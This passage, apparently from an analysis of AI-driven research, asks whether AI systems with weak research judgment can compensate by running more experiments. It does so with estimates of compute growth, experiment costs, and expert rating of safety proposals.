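METR's estimate also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where human judgment matters least. It shows that the need for people to direct research hasn't prevented a substantial speedup, but it is weak evidence about how long the speedup can continue.

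### Running more experiments instead

A company whose AI has weak taste can make up for it by running more experiments and keeping the best results. In the simplified model where a researcher with a taste of 4 runs the best of four ideas, a system that chooses at random can do as well by running all four, as long as the results aren't noisy. That would take four times the compute, or 16 times to match a taste of 16.

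Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose compute grew at that rate would need about 14 months to make up for a fourfold deficit in taste and 28 months for a sixteenfold one. Moving compute from final training runs to experiments would not shorten this much. By another estimate they cite, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 already went to experiments, so moving the rest would have increased experiment compute by only 11%.

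AI systems that do research also need compute to think. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Longer thinking can replace some experiments, but it uses compute that the remaining experiments could use.

When experiments are expensive, it may be cheaper to keep asking people which ones to run than to run them all. In the TASTE study, four safety researchers each spent about ten minutes rating a proposal. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts, that is about $79 per idea. Testing an idea for 40 hours on one H100 costs about $100, so a company might as well run every small experiment. When an experiment costs $100,000 and takes weeks, four ratings add almost nothing to the cost or the schedule. But the ratings would have to be good enough to help, and before discussion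 those researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Running more experiments also does little to help choose problems unless the results can be compared on a common score. If a company investigates four different safety questions, someone still has to judge which of the answers matters.
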